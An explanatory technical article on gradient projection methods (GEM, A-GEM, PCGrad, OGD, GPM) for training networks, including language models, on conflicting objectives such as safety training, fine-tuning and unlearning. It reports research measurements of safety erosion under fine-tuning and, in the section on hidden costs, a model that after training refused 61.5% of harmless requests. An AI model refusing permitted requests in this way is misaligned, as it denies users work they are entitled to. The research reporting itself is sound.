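# Gradient projection between conflicting training objectives: what it protects and what it costs

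## Training one model on two objectives

Gradient projection trains a neural network on one objective without undoing what it has learned for another. At each training step, it compares the weight changes that would serve each objective and, where they oppose each other, deletes the opposing part of one of them. Researchers first developed the technique to keep networks from forgetting earlier tasks. More recently, they have applied it to large language models in safety training, in fine-tuning that should leave safety behaviour intact, and in unlearning, which removes particular knowledge from a trained model. The technique offers a mathematical guarantee for one objective, but the other loses whatever the deleted part would have contributed.

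### Losses, gradients and small steps

A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. A language model has billions of them. The loss measures how bad the output is. For a language model, the loss is usually high when the model gives a low probability to the word that comes next in the text. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each training step computes it on a new batch of examples and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets the length of the move.

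For a small enough move, a simple formula predicts the effect on the loss. Write θ for the weights, L for the loss, g for its gradient, η for the learning rate and d for the update direction, so that one step replaces θ with θ − ηd. Then

L(θ − ηd) − L(θ) ≈ −η⟨g, d⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. It is positive when two directions broadly agree, zero when they are perpendicular and negative when they oppose each other. In ordinary training d is g, so the inner product is the squared length of g and the loss falls. The formula is a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight slope over the step and ignores curvature. The guarantees of projection methods depend on this approximation.

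The formula also holds when d and g come from different losses, so it predicts how a step taken for one objective changes the loss of another. If the inner product of the two gradients is negative, a small step for either objective raises the loss of the other, which is called gradient conflict.

### Why adding the gradients slows both objectives

The default way to train on two objectives is to minimize a weighted sum of their losses, L₁ + λL₂, where λ sets how much the second counts. *CRLoMTL* (2026) describes this as the standard formulation in multi-task learning, the study of single models that perform several tasks. The gradient of this sum is the weighted sum of the two gradients, which causes problems when they conflict.

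A toy network has two weights, λ = 1, and gradients (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. Either gradient alone would lower its own loss at a rate of 1 per unit of learning rate. The inner product of the two gradients is −0.6. Their sum is (0.4, 0.8), which has an inner product of 0.4 with each gradient, so both losses still fall, but at 40% of the speed. If the second gradient is three times as long, (−1.8, 2.4), the sum becomes (−0.8, 2.4). The second loss then falls at a rate of 7.2 instead of 9, while the first loss rises at a rate of 0.8. Conflict proportionally slows the objective with the smaller gradient more, and can reverse its progress.

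In *CORD*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on task rewards and on guidance from a teacher model at the same time. In one log from a simulated shopping task, the two gradients conflicted in 48.2% of mini-batches, the small samples of data used for each update. Two random directions in a space of very many dimensions also conflict about half the time, but their cosine (the inner product divided by both lengths, which ranges from −1 to 1) is close to zero. The frequency of conflict therefore means little without knowing how strongly the gradients conflict.

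Changing λ does not remove a conflict between the objectives. As Yu and colleagues point out, a positive λ rescales the inner product of the two gradients but does not change its sign. A different λ can shift the damage from one objective to the other, but the opposing part stays in the update.

Gradient projection designates one objective as the protected objective, whose loss the update must not raise, and leaves its gradient, the protected gradient, unchanged. It splits the other objective's gradient, the candidate gradient, into a part along the protected gradient and a part perpendicular to it. It removes the first part, called the removed component, and keeps the perpendicular part, which to first order has no effect on the protected loss. Some methods project only when the gradients conflict (conflict-only projection), while others project at every step (always-on projection). Some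 methods protect a set of directions, called a protected subspace, instead of a single gradient.

### What the protected objective is

In continual learning, a model learns a sequence of tasks, and the protected objective is performance on the old ones. The central problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which weight changes that help with the new task damage what the model learned from earlier tasks. The survey *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between plasticity, the ability to learn the new objective, and stability, the ability to keep what the model learned before. A model with frozen weights has perfect stability, so a good score on old tasks means little without a measure of what the model has learned since. The survey sorts the remedies into four families. Replay mixes earlier data into the new training, regularization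 penalizes drift from the old weights or outputs, and architectural methods give each task its own modules. The fourth family, which includes projection, controls the direction of the updates.

Safety training comes later in the life of a language model, after it has learned from a huge body of text. A few techniques recur:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of example answers.
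- Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. When all attempts score the same, there is little to learn from.
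- Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are compatible with all of these. The original weights stay fixed and training adjusts only small added matrices, which saves memory and computation.

Training that makes a model safer may make it worse at other things. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax, or the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits the first study of it to Askell and colleagues in 2021. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as the score on a suite of general tests before safety training minus the score afterwards. The loss can vary greatly between tests. In their experiments with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, SFT followed by DPO raised the score on StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, from 56.59 to 99.87. The score on IFEval, which tests instruction-following,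 fell from 67.28 to 43.25, while the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell only from 71.07 to 69.00. The size of the tax also depends on how one trains and tests, so *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

In this setting, projection modifies the safety gradient to protect general ability. It can only address the part of the loss in ability that comes from interfering gradients. Sun and colleagues name other causes, including the choice of data, misspecified objectives and badly calibrated refusals.

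The roles reverse when someone fine-tunes an already safe model for their own task. Then the existing safety behaviour needs protection, and the candidate gradient comes from the new task.

In unlearning, the forget set holds data whose knowledge the model must lose, such as private records or hazardous information, and the retain set holds data whose knowledge it must keep. Loss on the retain set is the protected objective. The most direct way to unlearn is to raise the loss on the forget set by moving along its gradient instead of against it. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) explains that forgetting therefore works against retention when the two gradients point in similar directions. For the definition of conflict given above to hold, the candidate must be the negative of the forget-set gradient.

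### Forgetting and the erosion of safety

Models learn safety behaviour, and later training can weaken it much as it weakens performance on an earlier task. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) therefore treated safety alignment as the first task and a user's fine-tuning as the second. They gave LLaMA2-7B safety training, fine-tuned it on harmless data and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that draw an unsafe response. The rate was 66.0% after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, 46.4% after Python programming and only 6.2% after classifying film reviews.

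Longer sequences of harmless tasks erode safety too. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two models on code, German-language summarization and science questions in all six possible orders. Average attack success rose from 52.1% to 68.7% on Mistral-7B and from 5.8% to 33.5% on Llama-3-8B, and no order brought either model back to its starting level. A task's effect also depended on what the model had been trained on before. On Llama, the science questions added fewer than 5 percentage points to attack success when they came first, but about 13 and 22 points in the two orders where they came last.

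The symptom looks the same, but it is less clear whether the mechanism is the same. In *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine between the gradients of the user's task and a safety loss. It was 0.02 on harmless data, −0.05 when a quarter of the examples were harmful, and −0.16 when all of them were. Based on these numbers, gradient conflict explains the damage from harmful data but doesn't seem to explain the damage from harmless data.

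The 0.02 average is weak evidence against a role for conflict in the erosion. The default task in those experiments was the film-review dataset, which also did little harm in the tests on LLaMA2-7B, and an average near zero can result from many batches with opposite signs. A-GEM, a 2018 projection method that Alssum and colleagues included in their comparison, provides better evidence. It alters an update only when the task gradient conflicts with a gradient computed on stored safety examples. On the mathematics data, it cut attack success from 66.0% to 0.9%. If conflict had played no part in the erosion, A-GEM should have changed very little.

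### Four kinds of hidden cost

A projection method typically comes with a guarantee about the protected loss and a headline score. Projection can also cause harm that neither of these shows, in any of four places.

The most obvious drawback is slower learning of the candidate objective, because projection removes part of its steepest descent direction. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which protects reasoning ability during safety training, cautions that severe conflict can greatly shrink the safety gradient, so it favours the reasoning examples that conflict with that gradient least. For unlearning, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that no permitted update can change the model's internal representations of the forget set if they lie entirely within the protected directions. The candidate's loss may even rise, because the protected gradient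 remains in the update at full strength. In the toy example with the longer second gradient, plain addition raised the first loss at a rate of 0.8, while protecting the second objective by projection raises it at a rate of 1.16.

Projection can also remove transfer, the improvement in one objective that comes from training on the other. When two gradients agree, the shared part of the candidate lowers both losses. Conflict-only projection keeps that part, but always-on projection removes it because it removes everything in the protected direction.

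Protection can still fail, because the guarantee that the safety loss does not increase applies to a small step, in exactly the computed direction, on the examples in the current batch. Yu and colleagues note that AdamW, a widely used optimizer, can change the update's direction after projection through its momentum and its separate scaling of each weight. Harmful training data is a bigger problem. When Alssum and colleagues made a tenth of the fine-tuning data harmful, attack success under A-GEM rose from below 2% to between 6.8% and 16.6%, depending on the task. Those rates are far lower than the 76.7% to 86.9% under plain fine-tuning, but considerably higher than the guarantee would suggest.

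Finally, a model can lose abilities that the reference data, the examples used to compute the protected gradient, do not represent. These examples are nearly always a substitute for a fuller set. In unlearning, for example, Wang and colleagues observe that limits on storage, privacy and access often make the complete retain set unavailable, so they use texts on neighbouring subjects and some general prose instead. In the DPO experiments of *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun and colleagues protected Qwen2.5-7B with reference data on helpfulness alone. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 3.33 before safety training to 1.94, compared with 1.57 without protection. With reference data on truthfulness, the SimpleQA score was 3.17, but the instruction-following score was 61.74, below the 63.22 from unprotected training.

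This kind of damage is easy to miss when only performance on the trained tasks is measured. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found a case with a form of replay, so the problem is not limited to projection. Their Mistral model kept its scores on all three tasks and became much safer, but after training it refused 61.5% of a set of harmless requests that looked suspicious, up from 13.0%.

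## Projecting against a reference gradient

At each training step, the simplest projection methods compute the protected gradient on stored or reference examples and compare the candidate gradient with it. Researchers developed these methods on small networks between 2017 and 2020, and papers from 2026 apply nearly the same formulas to language models.

### One constraint for each old task

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced GEM, which keeps a small sample of examples from every task. While the network learns a new task, its loss on each old task's sample must not rise above the level it had when the new task began. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used the samples as constraints because training directly on so few examples would overfit to them. They also chose to limit the loss rather than hold the network's old outputs fixed, so that the network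 could still improve on old tasks.

Testing this condition directly would require a copy of the old network. GEM avoids the copy by checking each update separately: if no single step raises an old loss, the loss cannot end up higher. For a small step, the sign of an inner product settles the matter. GEM computes the candidate gradient b on the new task and a gradient gₖ on the stored examples of each old task k. If no ⟨gₖ, b⟩ is negative, it uses b unchanged. Otherwise it replaces b with the closest vector z that satisfies every constraint:

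minimize ½‖z − b‖² subject to ⟨gₖ, z⟩ ≥ 0 for every old task k

The double bars denote length. A problem of this kind, with a squared distance to minimize and linear constraints, is a quadratic program. It has one unknown per weight, which meant 1,109,240 unknowns for the network that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. However, the solution always has the form

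z = b + v₁g₁ + v₂g₂ + …, with every vₖ ≥ 0

GEM therefore only has to find the multipliers vₖ, one per old task, that make z as short as possible. This smaller problem, called the dual, has 19 unknowns during the last of 20 tasks. *A Fixed Version of Quadratic Program in Gradient Episodic Memory* (2021) corrects the original proof of this step.

On 20 tasks made of handwritten digits rotated by different angles, GEM reached an average accuracy of 86% after one pass through the data, compared with 53% for the same network without protection. On CIFAR-100, GEM's accuracy rose from 48.7% with 200 examples in memory to 65.4% with 5,120. The constraints cover only the stored examples, so a larger sample represents the old tasks better.

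These results come from a modified projection in which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato added a constant γ to every multiplier because it encouraged improvement on old tasks. They searched values from 0 to 1 and selected 0.5 on all three benchmarks. At 0.5, a corrected update contains at least half of every old-task gradient, so it also trains on the stored examples. *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction* (2024) calls γ "memory strength" and describes it as a stronger constraint.

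### One averaged constraint and its closed form

GEM needs a separate gradient for every old task at every step. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, replaced them with a single gradient a, computed on a random batch from the stored examples of all old tasks. One constraint remains, ⟨a, z⟩ ≥ 0, and the closest permitted vector has a closed form, here written b̃:

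b̃ = b − (⟨a, b⟩ / ‖a‖²) a, if ⟨a, b⟩ < 0

b̃ = b, otherwise

A short derivation shows that no smaller change would satisfy the constraint. Split the candidate into b = βa + p, where p is perpendicular to a and β = ⟨a, b⟩ / ‖a‖². Any possible replacement splits the same way, into z = sa + q, with q perpendicular to a. Since q adds nothing to the inner product with a, ⟨a, z⟩ = s‖a‖², and the constraint becomes s ≥ 0. By Pythagoras' theorem,

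‖z − b‖² = (s − β)²‖a‖² + ‖q − p‖²

The two terms can be minimized separately. The second is smallest when q = p. The first is smallest when s is as close to β as the constraint allows, so s = β if β ≥ 0 and s = 0 if β < 0. When the gradients conflict, β < 0, so the unique closest permitted vector is p, the perpendicular part of the candidate.

Take a protected gradient a = (3, 4) and a candidate b = (1, −2). The inner product is 3 − 8 = −5, so a step along b would raise the protected loss at a rate of 5 per unit of learning rate. The squared length of a is 25, which gives β = −0.2. The removed component is −0.2a = (−0.6, −0.8), and the projected candidate is

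b̃ = (1, −2) + 0.2 × (3, 4) = (1.6, −1.2)

The inner product of b̃ with a is 4.8 − 4.8 = 0, so to first order the protected loss no longer changes. The removed component has squared length 1 and b has squared length 5, so the projection removes 20% of b's energy. First-order progress on the candidate's own loss also falls by 20%, from ⟨b, b⟩ = 5 to ⟨b, b̃⟩ = 4.

The two percentages always match, and both equal the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients:

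removed energy = β²‖a‖² / ‖b‖² = ⟨a, b⟩² / (‖a‖²‖b‖²) = cos²

Progress on the candidate's loss is ⟨b, b̃⟩ = ‖b̃‖² = ‖b‖²(1 − cos²), so projection reduces it by the same share, cos². In the example, the cosine is −0.447, so progress falls by 20%. Weak conflicts reduce progress very little. A cosine of −0.1 reduces it by 1%, −0.5 by 25% and −0.9 by 81%. The average cosine of −0.16 that Yi and colleagues measured on entirely harmful fine-tuning data corresponds to a reduction of about 2.6%.

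Projection can therefore remove very little of the gradient even when conflict is frequent. *AEGIS* (2026), which uses projection to preserve a vision-language model's knowledge while training it to control robots, reports conflict in about half of the layers at any given step. Yet projection removed only 0.62% of the gradient energy on average and 3.35% at most. When projection removes so little, it also barely changes the update. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) reports that the two gradients of a model trained both to interpret and to generate images were almost perpendicular, so projecting them gave nearly the same update as adding them.

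### What averaging hides

Suppose that two old tasks have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that the candidate is (1, −0.5). The inner product of the candidate with the average old gradient, (0.5, 0.5), is 0.25. Because this is positive, A-GEM leaves the step unchanged, although the second old task's loss rises at a rate of 0.5. GEM checks each old task separately and projects the candidate to (1, 0). This keeps the second old task's loss level but reduces the rate of progress on the new task from 1.25 to 1.

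Checking every task also means intervening more often. Chaudhry and colleagues found that, as tasks accumulated, GEM had to project the gradient at almost every step, while A-GEM's projection rate levelled off far lower. This is plausible because if each of ten old tasks conflicted with the candidate half the time, independently of the others, fewer than one step in a thousand would satisfy all ten constraints. GEM can even block a step that would have lowered the average loss on the old tasks.

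GEM's stricter guarantee brought little benefit on new examples. After training on CIFAR-100 divided into tasks, accuracy on the stored examples of the worst-affected old task had fallen by 5 percentage points under GEM and by 15 under A-GEM. On test images, the drops were 14 and 15 points. Average test accuracy was also similar, at 61.2% for GEM and 62.3% for A-GEM. The methods differed mainly in speed. Chaudhry and colleagues describe A-GEM as about 100 times faster, but the training times they list imply that it was about 12 times faster on this benchmark and about 7 times faster on scrambled handwritten digits.

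The comparison looks similar in a small language model. *GEM-Style Constraints for PEFT with Dual Gradient Projection in LoRA* (Tekmen, Yin and Tong, 2026) applied the constraints only to the low-rank adapters of a 355-million-weight GPT-2. Over three news-classification tasks, GEM averaged 77.45% accuracy and A-GEM 76.01%, but GEM's results varied by more than 3 points between random seeds. Each projection took 1.96 seconds with GEM and about 0.0002 seconds with A-GEM. An approximate solver that runs a few steps of the dual problem on the graphics processor came within 0.04 points of GEM's accuracy and took about 0.002 seconds. Much of GEM's projection time therefore came from its exact solver, though the faster version still needs a gradient for each old task.

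### Projecting both gradients

GEM and A-GEM treat the old tasks as fixed and modify only the new task's gradient. When a model learns all its tasks at once, there may be no reason to favour one of them. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, therefore proposed PCGrad ("projecting conflicting gradients"), which modifies both gradients in a conflict and adds the results. They argue that conflict alone is harmless, since the summed gradient is still the right direction for lowering the summed loss. Conflict becomes a problem, they say, when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss surface curves sharply, because a step then helps the dominant task less, and harms the other more, than the first-order formula predicts.

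In the worked example, PCGrad, like A-GEM, replaces b with (1.6, −1.2), but it also replaces a with ã = (3, 4) + (1, −2) = (4, 2). The table compares the resulting update with the alternatives. Each rate is per unit of learning rate, and a negative number means the loss rises.

| Update | Direction | Rate of fall, protected loss | Rate of fall, candidate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate alone, b | (1, −2) | −5 | 5 |
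| A-GEM, b̃ | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 | 4 |
| Plain sum, a + b | (4, 2) | 20 | 0 |
| Protected gradient plus projected candidate, a + b̃ | (4.6, 2.8) | 25 | −1 |
| PCGrad, ã + b̃ | (5.6, 0.8) | 20 | 4 |

A-GEM's update contains only the projected candidate, so it holds the protected loss level without lowering it. Joint training usually adds the protected gradient as well, as Yu and colleagues do in CORD. The protected loss then falls at its full rate of 25, but in this example the candidate's loss rises.

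PCGrad lowers both losses in the example, and *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (2026) proves that it does so to first order for any two conflicting gradients that do not point in exactly opposite directions. Part of its advantage in the table comes from taking a longer step, 5.66 compared with 4.47 for the plain sum. PCGrad divides the progress differently between the two losses, and it lowers the combined loss at a rate of 4.24 per unit of distance, slightly below the plain sum's 4.47.

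Projection also does not correct an imbalance in gradient length. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) shows that PCGrad shortens both gradients by the same factor, so a gradient 3,400 times as long as the other stays 3,400 times as long. If the two point in exactly opposite directions, both projections are zero, and so is the update, even where the summed loss could still fall. The 2020 paper notes this possibility but describes it as unlikely in noisy mini-batches. In its experiments on 50 simulated robot-manipulation tasks, PCGrad learned about 70%, while ordinary joint training learned fewer than half.

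With three or more tasks, PCGrad projects each gradient against the others one at a time, in random order, so a later projection can undo an earlier one. Suppose a candidate (−1, −2, 2) conflicts with two other gradients, (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). Projecting it against the first gives (0, −2, 2), and projecting that against the second gives (−1, −1, 2), whose inner product with the first gradient is −1 again. GEM's joint projection gives (0, 0, 2), which satisfies both constraints but removes 56% of the candidate's squared norm.

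*A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) confirms that PCGrad's final update can still conflict with one of the tasks, and proposes repeating the projections until no conflict remains. Because the random order of the projections matters, *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) questions whether removing the conflicting part is always correct. Some recent work has returned to joint constraints. *UP-MOPD* (2026) describes a method for training one language model from several teacher models. It mixes the gradients from all subject areas, then finds the vector closest to that mixture that conflicts with none of them.

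Computation and memory are further obstacles when there are many tasks. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) estimates that with 136 tasks and a model with 3 billion weights, each PCGrad step would take 136 backward passes (the computations that produce gradients) and 9,180 pairwise comparisons. The gradients alone would fill about 816 gigabytes of memory.

### Which objective to protect and when to project

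Anyone using these methods with two objectives has to choose which one to protect. PCGrad avoids the choice by modifying both gradients. In continual learning the answer is usually the old tasks, but other settings offer different reasons:

- Priority. For unlearning, *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) protects the retain set and modifies the forgetting gradient, because it ranks retention first.
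- Resistance to forgetting. *CGL* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, protects the reinforcement-learning gradient from the gradient of supervised fine-tuning, because it associates the former with less forgetting.
- Reliability. *Geometric Gradient Rectification for Safe Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) protects the gradient from examples with verified labels. The candidate gradient comes from examples that the model has labelled itself, possibly wrongly.

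The choice also changes what a mixing weight can control, because the closed form depends on the direction of a but not its length. Yu and colleagues show for CORD that reducing the candidate's weight shrinks the removed component, but reducing the protected objective's weight leaves it unchanged. A protected objective with a weight of 0.001 therefore removes as much of the other gradient as one with a weight of 1. If someone gives an objective a tiny weight to limit its influence, protecting it may have a much larger effect than they intended.

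The other choice is between conflict-only and always-on projection. Conflict-only projection uses the closed form as it stands, while always-on projection replaces the constraint ⟨a, b̃⟩ ≥ 0 with ⟨a, b̃⟩ = 0. The two give the same result when the gradients conflict but can differ greatly when they agree. For example, the same a = (3, 4) and a helpful candidate b = (1, 2) have an inner product of 11. Conflict-only projection keeps b, which lowers the candidate's loss at a rate of 5 and the protected loss at a rate of 11. Always-on projection reduces b to (−0.32, 0.24), removing 96.8% of its squared norm. The projected gradient lowers the candidate's loss at a rate of 0.16 and no longer lowers the protected loss.

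Whether a conflict exists can also depend on how much of the network is compared. The original PCGrad joins the gradients for all shared weights into one long vector. The unlearning method above instead tests and projects the gradient for each module separately, so a conflict in one module does not alter the update in another. This also catches conflicts within a module that agreement elsewhere would cancel out in the total.

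### Stronger, weaker and loss-based corrections

When the gradients conflict, A-GEM subtracts a negative multiple of a, which adds a positive one. The projected candidate in the worked example is b + 0.2a. In effect, A-GEM computes a weighted sum and recalculates the weight at every step. It uses the smallest weight that stops the protected loss from rising, which is zero when there is no conflict. A fixed λ cannot do this because the required weight changes with the gradients. Several later methods keep the weighted sum but choose the weight differently.

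*Gradient Episodic Memory with a Soft Constraint for Continual Learning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adds more of the protected gradient than ordinary projection does. The method scales both gradients to length 1 and requires the inner product of the update with the protected gradient to be at least ε, a number between 0 and 1. Despite the name "soft constraint", any ε above zero is stricter than A-GEM's rule and also changes candidates that agree only weakly with the protected gradient. In the worked example, ε = 0.5 reduces the protected loss but leaves 58% of the candidate's first-order progress, compared with 80% after ordinary projection. The best values in the paper's search were about 0.07 on scrambled digits and 0.5 on CIFAR-100, so the right strength depends heavily on the tasks.

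A correction can also be weaker than full projection. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026), another method for training a language model from several teachers, requires the correction to preserve a minimum share of the candidate's length. It removes the whole opposing component if enough length remains, and otherwise removes only part of it. In the worked example, full projection preserves 89% of the length. With a minimum of 95%, the method would remove about 28% of the opposing component, and the protected loss would still rise, though at a rate of 3.6 instead of 5. The limit protects the candidate's learning but gives up the first-order guarantee.

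In *Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2019) introduced two versions of MEGA, a method that bases the weights of the two gradients on the losses. They noted that GEM and A-GEM always give the new task's gradient a weight of 1, even after the network has learned the task well. MEGA-I weights the old-task gradient by the ratio of the old loss to the new one. Once the new loss falls below a threshold, MEGA-I trains only on the stored examples. MEGA-II keeps the length of the new task's gradient but rotates it towards the old-task gradient by an angle that depends on both losses.

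Guo and colleagues also tested a version of MEGA-I with both weights fixed at 1, which adds the two gradients. The table gives average percentage accuracy after the last task on four image benchmarks.

| Method | Scrambled digits | CIFAR-100 | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-GEM | 89.32 | 61.28 | 61.82 | 44.95 |
| Both gradients added | 90.66 | 64.65 | 79.44 | 53.60 |
| MEGA-I | 91.10 | 66.10 | 79.67 | 54.82 |

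Plain addition beat A-GEM on all four benchmarks, by almost 18 points on the bird images, and adjusting the weights added at most another 1.5 points. A-GEM probably does worse because it uses the stored examples only to correct conflicts. When the gradients agree, the old-task gradient gets a weight of zero and the network learns nothing directly from the stored examples. Adding the gradients trains the network on those examples at every step, which is a form of replay.

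## Projecting out a protected subspace

GEM, A-GEM and MEGA keep examples from old tasks and compute gradients on them during later training. Privacy rules or limited storage can make keeping those examples impossible. Another family of methods processes the old data once, at the end of each task, and stores only the directions that span a protected subspace.

### Storing gradients of the outputs

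*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) introduced OGD. After each task, OGD runs a sample of the task's examples through the network and stores one gradient per example. Each is a gradient of the network's outputs, the raw scores for each class, rather than of the loss. A small step perpendicular to the gradient of a score leaves that score unchanged.

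The reason for this choice lies in how the two kinds of gradient are related. Write fⱼ for the score of class j, aⱼ for the probability the network gives to that class, and yⱼ for the correct answer (1 for the right class, 0 for the others). Then

∇L = Σⱼ (aⱼ − yⱼ) ∇fⱼ

Once the network has learned an example well, every aⱼ − yⱼ is close to zero, so the loss gradient almost vanishes. A later change in the scores could still make the answer wrong, but the loss gradient carries little information about which changes to avoid.

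OGD first makes the stored gradients perpendicular to each other by the Gram-Schmidt procedure, which subtracts from each new gradient the parts that lie along directions already in the store. This gives directions v₁, v₂ and so on. During the next task, OGD replaces the candidate gradient g with

g̃ = g − Σᵢ (⟨g, vᵢ⟩ / ‖vᵢ‖²) vᵢ

Suppose the output gradients are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the candidate is (1, 2, 3). Subtracting the candidate's component along each raw gradient would give (−1.5, 0.5, 3), which still changes the first output. Gram-Schmidt turns the second gradient into (0, 1, 0), and the projection gives (0, 0, 3), which changes neither output. This removes 5/14, or about 36%, of the candidate's squared norm.

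Unlike A-GEM's formula, OGD's does not depend on the sign of the inner product. A-GEM protects a loss, which is harmed only when it increases, but OGD aims to keep an output fixed, and steps along +∇f and −∇f change that output equally. OGD therefore always applies its projection, which, as *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) points out, rules out further improvement on the old tasks.

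Farajtabar and colleagues divided handwritten digits into five tasks of two classes each. After training on all five, accuracy on the first task was 98.6% with OGD, 92.9% with A-GEM and 88.2% without protection. On five harder tasks with rotated digits, final accuracy on the first rotation was 75.6% with OGD and 72.6% with A-GEM, compared with 92.1% for joint training on all the data. One likely reason for the gap between OGD and joint training is that OGD computes its gradients at the old weights, and these gradients become less accurate as the weights move away.

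Storage is the main obstacle to using OGD on large models, because each stored gradient has one entry per weight. The digit network had about 89,000 weights, so 200 gradients took up over 100 times as much space as 200 images. For a language model with 7 billion weights, 200 gradients at two bytes per number would take up 2.8 terabytes per task. Each update also needs an inner product with every stored gradient, as *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) notes.

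### Storing the main directions of each layer's inputs

Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, found a much more compact description. Their method, GPM, relies on a property of linear layers, which multiply an input vector x by a weight matrix W. For one example, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is

G = δxᵀ

where δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. Each row of G is the input x multiplied by one entry of δ. Over a batch, each row is a weighted sum of the inputs. Training can therefore only move the rows of W in directions that the layer's inputs span. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a protected direction has 1,000 entries, while a full gradient has a million.

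After each task, GPM collects a layer's inputs for a sample of examples as the columns of a matrix K. Singular value decomposition (SVD) then finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the inputs' total squared length lies along them. GPM keeps the fewest directions that account for a share ε of that total and makes them the columns of a matrix M. During the next task, it replaces each gradient G with G − GMMᵀ. When that task ends, GPM subtracts the part of the new inputs that lies in the span of M's columns, then adds directions from the remainder to M until its columns account for a share ε of the new inputs' total squared length.

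On ten tasks of scrambled digits, GPM reached an average accuracy of 93.91%, compared with 82.56% for OGD, and used about 400 times less memory.

### Why the old outputs stay the same

Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning*, stated the underlying condition directly. Their method, Adam-NSCL, requires each update Δ to a layer's weights to satisfy ΔK = 0, so every row of Δ must be perpendicular to every old input. It follows that

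(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK

The layer's outputs on the old inputs stay exactly as they were. The derivation uses no first-order approximation, so the result holds however large Δ is. It also holds for every weighted sum of the old inputs, because if x = Kc for some list of weights c, then Δx = ΔKc = 0.

The result extends to the whole network one layer at a time. The first layer's inputs are the data, which do not change. If its outputs do not change, the second layer receives the same inputs, and so on up to the final output. The condition has to hold in every layer, because otherwise a change in an early layer gives later layers inputs that K does not contain.

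K gains a column with every example, so Adam-NSCL stores the covariance matrix C = KKᵀ/N, where N is the number of columns. The size of C depends only on the layer's input dimension. Replacing K with C does not change the constraint. If ΔC = 0, then ΔKKᵀΔᵀ = 0, and the diagonal of that matrix contains the squared lengths of the rows of ΔK, so ΔK = 0 too. After each task, Adam-NSCL averages the new covariance into the old one. It then projects the Adam optimizer's update rather than the raw gradient, so Adam's rescaling cannot undo the projection.

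The derivation guarantees nothing about inputs outside the span of K, so an update can still change the output for a new example from an old task. Suppose a layer has weights (2, 1) and the single old input is (1, 0), which gives an output of 2. The update (0, 5) satisfies the condition and leaves this output at 2, but a slightly different input, (1, 0.1), now gives 2.6 instead of 2.1.

The derivation also covers only the weight matrices. Networks have other trainable parameters, such as those that rescale a layer's values, and these need separate protection. Saha and colleagues froze them after the first task, while Wang and colleagues added a penalty for changing them.

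Finally, keeping a network's outputs on old data fixed does not teach it to tell old classes from new ones. When Saha and colleagues trained a network on the ten digits one at a time and had it choose among all ten, GPM reached 70.67% accuracy and lost 26 percentage points to forgetting. A method that replayed generated examples of earlier digits reached 81.80%. Saha and colleagues concluded that some replay is probably unavoidable in this setting.

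### Which singular values count as zero

Noise in real data makes the inputs vary at least slightly in every direction, so no singular value is exactly zero, and only a zero update satisfies ΔK = 0. Every method in this family therefore needs a cutoff.

GPM's cutoff is the share ε, which Saha and colleagues set between 0.95 and 1. Adam-NSCL counts a singular value of C as zero if it is at most *a* times the smallest, with *a* set to 10 or 30. The two rules can give quite different results. If C has singular values of 100, 5, 0.04 and 0.01, Adam-NSCL with *a* = 10 protects the first two directions and frees the last two. GPM with ε = 0.95 protects only the first, which accounts for 95.2% of the sum of the singular values.

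Old inputs still have small components along the freed directions, so updates along those directions change the old outputs a little, and the changes can add up over many steps. The cutoff is also based on how much the inputs vary along a direction, which is not the same as how much the correct answer depends on it.

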